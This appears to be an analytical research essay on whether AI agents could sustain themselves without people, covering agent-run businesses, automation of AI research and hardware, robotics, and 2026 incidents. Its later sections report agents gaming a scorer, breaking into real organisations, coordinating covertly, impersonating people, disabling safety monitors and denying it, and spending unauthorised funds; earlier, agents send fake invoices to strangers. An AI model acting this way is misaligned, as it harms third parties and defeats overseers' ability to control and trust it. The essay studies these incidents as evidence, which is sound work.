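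Qwen 3.8 sent so much unwanted email that providers blocked it, so it sent invoices to 50 strangers instead. The invoices totalled $12,350 for work that nobody had ordered, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). Bottleneck Labs cancelled them. Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views and then did nothing for most of the remaining time. GPT-5.6 came closest to ordinary trading. Its $58 of advertising brought 48 visitors and one attempted order for $19, which the customer never paid for.

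Andon Labs ran a similar test with newer models and stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing and spent very little. Faisal's figures still need confirmation.

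Most businesses started by people would also lose money in their first three days, so the tests are weak evidence about what agents could earn in a year. The fake invoices are more informative, because even with more time, an agent that behaved this way would probably lose its accounts before it found customers.

### Whether Cotra's example still holds

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do some useful things that people can, such as manage a profitable vending machine. That example was already doubtful if "profitable" means taking in more than the goods cost. Project Vend's shops had mostly reached that point by December 2025 with models released before Opus 4.5, although people approved the purchases and filled the machines.

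Nobody has published a result that refutes her on the stricter test, which counts computing and all human help as costs. The simulations suggest that the newest models could run a machine at a profit if the customers were honest and somebody restocked it. An agent would also have to cope with customers like the *Journal*'s reporters, who cleared out all the stock.

### Agents that live on cryptocurrency

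Cryptocurrency seems to offer an agent an easier way to hold money. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend what is in it, and no bank has to approve the account. Two agents from 2024 became well known for having money of their own.

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts on X. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after it asked him for money. That autumn an anonymous outsider created a joke cryptocurrency based on its posts. Truth Terminal promoted the currency, and people sent the chatbot coins that were soon worth more than a million dollars on paper. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, vetted its posts and looked after its wallet.

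In the game Freysa, the developers told an agent never to release the money in a wallet, and players paid a fee for each message they sent trying to change its mind. The fees raised the prize to about $47,000 before somebody won it.

| Agent | Who supplied the capital | Who set up or held the accounts | Where the income came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius | The experimenters | The experimenters, who checked purchases | Snacks and novelties sold to office staff |
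| Luna | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Shop sales |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs | None |
| Truth Terminal | Andreessen, then holders of the coin | Its creator | Publicity |
| Freysa | Its developers and the players | Its developers | Fees for a game about the agent |

Server companies accept payment whether or not the customer earned the money through useful work, so Truth Terminal could have paid for years of computing. But people sent it money because a chatbot with a fortune was new and amusing. A thousand copies would have to share that attention, and most would earn almost nothing. Publicity can therefore fund one famous agent, but it is a poor way to support a growing population of agents. Coins are also worth much less when an agent tries to sell a large number of them at once.

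Publicity can also keep an agent going by giving its backers a reason to cover its losses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market, the shop Luna runs, except as marketing for Andon Labs. The founders told Observer (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026) that they want to learn what such agents can and can't do. For either purpose, the shop could stay open for three years without ever making a profit, so its survival would be weak evidence that Luna can support itself.

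### What a human owner changes

No major legal system treats an AI as a person, so an AI can't sign a lease or employ anyone in its own name. Luna chose its staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and handles their pay when Luna cancels a shift. In the online tests, people had already supplied the bank and payment accounts, so the agents didn't have to pass the identity checks that also make it harder for an AI to copy itself.

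A company can own property and hold accounts. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow a company to have no human members and be run entirely by software. Other scholars dispute this. Even if he is right, a person would have to set the company up, and a bank could still refuse it an account.

An agent can make real profits even if a human owns it, just as a restaurant can pay its own way although its owner could close it tomorrow. Ownership affects a different part of the claim, whether the agent could keep running against somebody's wishes. An owner who controls the accounts can stop the payments, and a cryptocurrency wallet prevents this only if nobody else has a copy of the key. If the agent has paid its server bill months in advance, freezing its money won't stop it immediately.

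In practice, an owner may have little reason to intervene. If an agent covered all its costs and sent its owner $1,000 a month, the owner would lose that income by shutting it down, and might stop checking how the agent earned the money.

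## How much of AI research and hardware production could run without people

An AI with money can stay running only while there are people to buy from. Without them, AI systems would have to do their own research, make their own chips and generate their own electricity. Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and the production of AI hardware and power, to determine how fast all other sectors automate. Her removal test, which measures how a sector's output would change if the people left, applies to both.

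### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work was at AL4, called "leads", in August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

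Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the ratings may be too high. But the same bias would presumably have raised February's figure too, so the increase is better evidence than the 26% itself.

The zero at AL5 matters most for the removal test, because AL5 is the only level at which the AI would find the problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution. But that zero describes how Anthropic works now, so it doesn't show what the agents would manage if everyone left.

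OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of all the hours worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also counts time that agents spend on dead ends.

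When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people still intervened at least once in more than half of cases. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, and each had an even chance of succeeding without help, all ten would do so in about one in a thousand projects. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because researchers sometimes intervene to save time when the agent would have succeeded by itself.

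OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. That small share is weak evidence about ability, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue is more informative. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

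Agents have already taken over a small part of AI research, some of the troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

A less encouraging outside study, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research by AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the study found a range of weaknesses, both in execution and in taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Four attempts are too few to show how often AI would fail. Models do much better when they repeat research that people have already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which models try to reproduce a published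 paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum fifteen months later. In that test, people have already chosen the question and found a way to answer it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

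These figures allow a rough comparison with parity, the stage at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, removing the AI would cut the pace from 1.9 to about 1.2, a loss of 38%. Parity would require that removing the people cut the pace by less than 38%, which seems unlikely at present because METR found that researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

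Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls in October, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company's measured progress had only about doubled. Both figures could be right if the work that AI speeds up is only part of what limits progress. But in May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because few people took part and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

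METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate without growth in the number of researchers, the computing power for training or any other outside input.

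Whether AI progress could accelerate by itself is a different question from whether AI could do without people. This calculation fixes the number of researchers but does not remove them. Progress could therefore accelerate by itself at a company that would collapse without its staff. Fully automated research could also slow down if each new idea were harder to find than the last.

In simplified notation, their condition is

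$$r \times s \times k > 1$$

- $s$ is the proportional rise in research effort when the AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- $r$ is the percentage rise in *algorithmic efficiency* for each 1% rise in research effort. Efficiency doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.
- $k$ is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

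Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate $k$ at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if $s$ is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, a one-point improvement raises research effort, and therefore efficiency, by 15%, which adds about one more point.

Their estimate of $s$ is only 9%. In early 2025 AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and by spring 2026 engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Models had improved by about 16 points in between, and a 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold. With $s$ at 9%, a one-point improvement leads to a further 0.6 points or so, then 0.3, and so on, and the total levels off at about 2.4 points.

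The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also pair a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the index score of Claude Opus 4.8. But the result depends at least as much on $r$. They list several published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and choosing a different one can reverse the answer. Throughout the table, research effort triples each year.

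| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | $r$ | Value of $s$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times, the figure they use | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, 9% would be enough. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because the highest covers every stage of training and the other two cover only the first. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold now, which would lower $r$. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is therefore only weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues expect $s$ to rise as models improve.

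Even a self-sustaining loop could stall. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs to a hundredth. Training would still need 50.5% of the original computing power, so efficiency would less than double, and improving that step further would save almost nothing. Progress might also accelerate only in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, while skills that are harder to measure improve slowly.

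Forecasts vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study on whether the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and forecasters with strong records gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without people.

### Why Cotra thinks research without people is close

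Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy soon, partly because any progress at all would meet the standard. Agents can already work for long periods, start and instruct other agents, and leave notes for later ones. They also exist in the numbers she has in mind. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 running at any one time in August, though people direct them.

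There is also some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do. In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Running a research programme for a year is harder than choosing well at one point in a project that people have set up, but it requires some of the same skill.

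In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects adequacy within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy, where people only slow the work down, within another year. She thinks parity would be like having millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting AIs could then learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. If the feedback between AI and research turns out to be weak, she therefore has less reason to expect fast progress in robotics and the rest of the physical economy.

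A fair test of adequacy would give agents a fixed amount of computing power and six months without human contact. Researchers would then use a measure chosen in advance to compare the best training method the agents had found with the one they started from. Repeated failures by increasingly strong models would count against Cotra's view, as would a steady need for human intervention on long tasks even as agents improved at short ones.

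Success would count for less if the agents had only made existing code run faster, because such gains are limited. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

### The chain from quartz to electricity

Better algorithms may not be enough to keep improving AI without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, AI research without people would soon stall unless chip production could also run without people.

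The silicon in a chip starts as quartz. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon, refineries purify it, and other plants grow it into large crystals and slice them into wafers. Chip factories build circuits on the wafers in hundreds of steps, using machines that other companies make. The finished chips go into data centres, which need electricity, cooling and network connections. The times in the table are rough guesses at how soon stopping each step would affect running AIs.

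| Step | What machines do | What people still do | When a stoppage would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Dig, haul, melt and purify | Deal with breakdowns and difficult ground | Months to years |
| Making chip-factory equipment | Cut and measure precise parts | Assemble, install and adjust the machines | Years |
| Making chips | Move wafers and carry out most processing steps | Tune the processes and repair equipment | Years |
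| Running data centres | Assign computing work and detect faults | Replace failed parts and maintain the cooling | Days to months |
| Power and networks | Balance supply and demand | Supply fuel, maintain power stations and repair cables | Hours to days |

Chips already in use would last for years after the last chip factory closed, but they would stop almost immediately if the power failed. AIs left alone would therefore need to maintain their power supply long before they needed to make new chips. Chip factories matter more for AIs' ability to multiply, which Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency also requires.

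Some necessary jobs are easy to overlook. The list of technologies in Yamakawa's study includes supplying spare parts and protecting equipment from weather and animals. In their debate, Cotra and Lee also mention climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling under buildings to connect them.

There are more figures for AI research than for this chain. Cotra wants a map of the chain that would show how much of the work is automated in power production and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Without that map, her figure of tens of millions of people remains a guess, though Lee agrees with it.

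Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies could take over any parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate. That wouldn't remove local opposition to data centres, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### Robot hands, repairs and numbers

Cotra estimates that humanoid robot production is in the thousands or tens of thousands. The robots can walk and pick things up, but she agrees with Lee that they aren't very useful yet. She thinks their main weakness is their software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make many existing robots useful.

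Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive but is easier for a robot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot because they lack sensors that can record what a hand feels. The usual reply is that other sensors could make up for this, just as lidar, which measures distance with lasers, makes up for the limits of a car's cameras. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

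When a robot can't do a job, having a skilled person control it remotely can help show whether the problem is its body or its software. If the person can do the job through the robot's hands, better software should eventually be able to do it too. If not, better software alone probably won't be enough.

Lee's second objection concerns durability. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor won't pay for itself. For an AI population without human help, cost would matter less than the amount of work that repairs take. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks, and fixing it takes 10 hours of other robots' work, including making the new part. Repairs then take up a tenth of the robots' work. If fixing it took 100 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else.

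There would also have to be many robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asks whether one should extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth, if none wore out. If production tripled each year, it would pass 100 million in the tenth. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore arithmetically possible if a few million robots are enough or production grows very fast. Lee would reply that this growth hasn't started, because no good enough robot exists.

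### Know-how in chip factories

Lee's worry about unwritten knowledge is strongest for chip factories, where thousands of specialists know how to keep particular machines working. He doubts that owners would gain much by replacing these specialists. Machines probably do most of the routine work already, and people are there to deal with breakdowns, so factories might not produce chips any faster without them.

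Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and new factories elsewhere struggle to find trained staff. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the new ones lack expertise that is hard to write down.

This makes the last few jobs in a factory harder to automate than their number suggests. If the remaining staff deal only with rare faults, an AI has few examples of each to learn from. It would have to diagnose unfamiliar faults by experiment, as Cotra expects, and each failed experiment could ruin expensive wafers. More efficient learning would therefore support her argument more than further automation of routine work would.

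### Specialised machines, humanoids and stranger paths

Lee expects specialised robots to prevail in most jobs because they are cheaper, last longer and are easier to repair. A robot bolted to the floor doesn't need legs if a person brings it the parts. This is a sensible way to run a factory, but it keeps people in the process, because the owner has little reason to pay for a machine to replace the person who carries the parts.

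Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do most of the remaining work. She compares this with software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but conversation, coding and essay writing arrived together once developers trained models on very broad data. If physical skills develop the same way, nobody would need to design a separate machine for every obscure job in the supply chain. The comparison is weaker on cost, because every robot has to be built, whereas copying a program is almost free.

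She also thinks AI might not need robots, because very capable systems could direct laboratory research that leads to microscopic machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. He points out that nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency, even though aeroplanes are in some ways far more sophisticated than birds. Self-healing skin may be just as hard to imitate with steel and plastic.

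### What each of them would watch

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance within twenty and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They agree on most of what would change their minds over the next two or three years.

| What to watch | Faster than Lee expects | Slower than Cotra expects |
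|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Dexterity and touch improve steadily | Little change, even with heavy spending |
| Humanoid robots | Output rises rapidly, even if the robots are mediocre | Few buyers outside research and display |
| Cost and repair | Cheap robots that work for months between repairs | Frequent returns to the factory |
| General-purpose control | Robots cope with unfamiliar places and objects | Robots fail when their surroundings change slightly |
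| The AI supply chain | Machines take over more tasks at every step | People keep the same jobs |

Google DeepMind has released videos of robots adapting to small changes in their surroundings, and Cotra expects this technology to improve noticeably in the next couple of years. If it stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot path. She couldn't rule out the path through microscopic machines in the same way, because a breakthrough there might come with little warning.

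Cotra and Lee disagree about what a shortage of humanoid robots would mean. If specialised machines spread through mines and factories while few companies bought humanoids, Cotra would still count that as progress, but Lee would take it as a sign that people remained essential. Counting the people the supply chain still needed would show who was right.

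## Reading the incidents of 2026 as evidence

The incidents of 2026 concern digital persistence, in which people still maintain the computers. This is a weaker form of independence than doing without people altogether, which also depends on robots and chip factories. In the best-documented cases, agents broke into real organisations or tried to deceive real people without authorisation. The strength of this evidence about persistence depends on what the agents were trying to do and whether they kept anything afterwards.

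### Three cases from the summer

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests in which tens of thousands of agents had to break into practice targets. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Over the following days, agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, where the company detected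 suspicious activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. In one run Claude published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

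The third case took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first security alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

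### The same questions for each case

The Decoder reports that METR has proposed questions that any inquiry into such an incident should answer, including which safeguards were active and whether copies of a model colluded. The questions in this table are narrower and concern persistence.

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the agent pursuing its assigned task? | Yes, though largely by trying to cheat | Yes | Yes |
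| Did it try to outlast the task? | Agents left notes and tools for later ones | No sign of it | One left accounts for later agents to use |
| Did it seek resources beyond the task? | Passwords and outside computers, for a shared effort to cheat | It tried to get money for one step of the task | It opened accounts under false names |
| Did copies coordinate? | Yes, about 1,200 of them | None reported | Yes, on a small scale |
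| Did people's choices make it possible? | Unsolvable tasks, reduced safeguards, a restart after warnings | A connection that the instructions said did not exist | Open internet access, filters off, no live monitoring |
| Could people stop it? | Yes, once they noticed | Nobody noticed until later | Yes, within an hour of the alert |

In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes this is already happening. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". In these three cases people could stop the agents once they knew about them, but often took a long time to find out. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of three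 incidents from June only in August or September.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

METR's investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand the scorer, the program that would grade their work, rather than to steal the answers to their test. The investigators used AI to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Survival isn't among the seven motives that METR lists.

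Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They soon worked out what answers the scorer expected, but thought it would also read the records of their work and reject answers they hadn't earned. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face how to fool this check. But OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks with the answers they already had.

The percentages are rough. The investigators had no time to examine the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some causes of its behaviour. The main finding is more credible than the exact numbers because it fits the fact that the agents spent days on ways to trick a grader.

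They also knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part for ethical reasons and none that tried to alert a person.

### What outlasted the individual agents

Many agents behaved in ways that make little sense if they wanted to keep running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, but apparently went ahead. When Hugging Face cut off the last agents, two of those that METR quotes decided to wait to see whether access came back, and a third posted a notice that access was gone. An agent determined to stay would probably have looked for another way in, as these agents had often done when something blocked their work.

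The agents' practice of leaving messages outlasted every individual agent. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the software the agents used to communicate, but new agents started another within about a day of the restart. After 13 July, a later group found that second board and adopted a method its predecessors had invented for proving who had written a message. The practice could continue without any agent surviving because the notes and the underlying model stayed the same. But it depended on OpenAI launching new agents, so the agents were quite unlike a program that finds its own computers to run on.

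Training can preserve a habit too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the attack. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, suggests that earlier training had rewarded it. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to recur. If so, a harmful habit could pass from one version of a model to the next without any version trying to preserve itself.

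### Money and computing power

To keep running, an agent would need resources it could hold on to. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed a broader interest in shared computers or passwords, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is more worrying than the search for the scorer, because an agent could later use that access for any purpose.

The known attempts to get money were more closely tied to a task. Claude needed an email address to publish its software package, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. In June a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the funds to finish a task. According to Forlini, it had first questioned whether it had permission,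 then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

ROME, an experimental agent from Alibaba, is harder to explain this way. In December 2025 its researchers noted unauthorised behaviour that included attempts to mine cryptocurrency, which earns coins in exchange for computing work. Mining could help an agent pay its own costs, so this is closer to self-support than the wallet is. The evidence would be much stronger if ROME had kept the coins and spent them on computing for itself, but Hindustan Times reports only the attempts.

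### Failures of configuration, and what that leaves unexplained

Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own or copying itself elsewhere. An engineer at Hugging Face took a similar view of the July attack, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's staff had chances to prevent that attack. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. The company investigated, fixed the flaw it found and approved a restart three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

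This view explains how the agents got access better than it explains what they did with it. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on each time. Mythos 5 suspected the same but convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. At AISI, a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI concluded that its incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

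More importantly, an agent can persist harmfully without wanting to survive. An agent with an unsolvable task and instructions to keep trying has a reason to continue as long as it has computing power. Defenders would face much the same problem whatever its motive, although this kind of agent should stop once it finishes or its operators withdraw the task. Configuration failures are therefore one way persistence could begin. Better configuration would have prevented much of what happened this summer, but it would be less effective against an agent that can find its own way around the restrictions, as OpenAI's did.

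### How far the odds should move

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that some current AI system could keep itself running for months against its operators' wishes, and would do so without special prompting. An incident with a likelihood ratio of 2 would double the odds from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, raising the probability to about 9.5%.

Three independent incidents of that strength would multiply the odds by eight, giving 8 to 19, or about 30%. When incidents are related, each one counts only for what it adds to those before it:

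$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2, E_3 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2, E_3 \mid \text{not } H)} = L_1 \times L_2 \times L_3$$

Here $L_1$ is the ratio for the first incident, $L_2$ the ratio for the second given the first, and $L_3$ the ratio for the third given the first two. Suppose one cause, such as giving agents unsolvable hacking tasks, made all three likely. After the first incident, the second might have a probability of 90% if the hypothesis is true and 85% if it is false. $L_2$ is then only about 1.06.

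| Relation between the three incidents | Ratios | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 × 2 × 2 | 30% |
| Partly related | 2 × 1.4 × 1.4 | 17% |
| Nearly all due to one cause | 2 × 1.06 × 1.06 | 11% |

The three cases from the summer belong nearer the bottom of this table. All three happened in tests where the task was to break into computers and some safeguards were off. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each appear in two of the three cases, and Anthropic looked for its incidents because of OpenAI's.

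Runs within a single case can also depend on each other. At AISI, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and five other models took none in 44 runs. But one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them, so the nine runs were not all independent decisions to break the rules.

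No agent was seen trying to copy itself or hold on to computers after its test, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose there would be an even chance of seeing such an attempt if the hypothesis were true, and almost no chance otherwise. Seeing none would then halve the odds and bring 11% back down to about 6%. The full reduction isn't justified, though, because METR examined events only up to 13 July. Agents were breaking into more of OpenAI's systems between then and 19 July, when they had the best opportunity to establish themselves.

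The incidents are much stronger evidence for a different claim, that agents will sometimes break rules and laws to complete a task. People have observed this directly rather than inferring it from weak signs.

### Likely false alarms

Agents in simulated worlds can trade, form alliances, have offspring and avoid death. If the rules reward a character for staying alive, its efforts to do so show that the model can play the game, but they reveal little about what it would do on a real server. It is more dangerous when a model mistakes the real world for a simulation. Claude treated real companies as part of an exercise, and AISI still can't say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

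*Social networks for agents* can be misleading because people may be behind the posts. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, drew attention for posts in which agents seemed to found religions or complain about humans. But a person could tell an agent what to post, or post through its account. Before treating such posts as coordination, one would need to know who wrote the agents' instructions and whether the agents did anything beyond posting.

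*Talk of survival* is the weakest sign when the prompt invites it. A model trained on many stories about machines that fear death can easily write another. If a leading prompt would produce such talk 95% of the time when the persistence hypothesis is true and 90% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and a 5% estimate rises to about 5.3%.

Incident counts can also give a false impression of a trend. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. That 8% rise could come from more people using agents or reporting what the agents do. The August rate amounts to about 340 incidents in a month, while IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list by the security company Manifold with only 59 from July 2025 to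 September 2026, so the two groups must be counting very different things.

### Incidents since October

The cases from October and November are varied, but none clearly shows an AI sustaining itself. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Early that month, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened tools meant to catch misbehaviour, and one then denied it, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring. A general tendency to evade monitoring would matter a great deal for whether an AI could sustain itself.

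In a case from 20 October, Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and told them never to give up. The agents probed Epoch AI's real website, and some impersonated its staff, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on BleepingComputer's report. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed and went back to the real one. This is good evidence that agents can get around restrictions, but poor evidence that they persist unprompted, since the researchers had told them to persist.

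On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after a reset of its context, had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist hidden instructions, but isn't certain.

It is too early to conclude that nothing worse happened in the autumn. In Manifold's list, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. At that pace, fewer than half of the incidents that began in October or November would be public by early December. The true delay is probably longer, because the list can't include undisclosed incidents. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

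### What would have been stronger evidence

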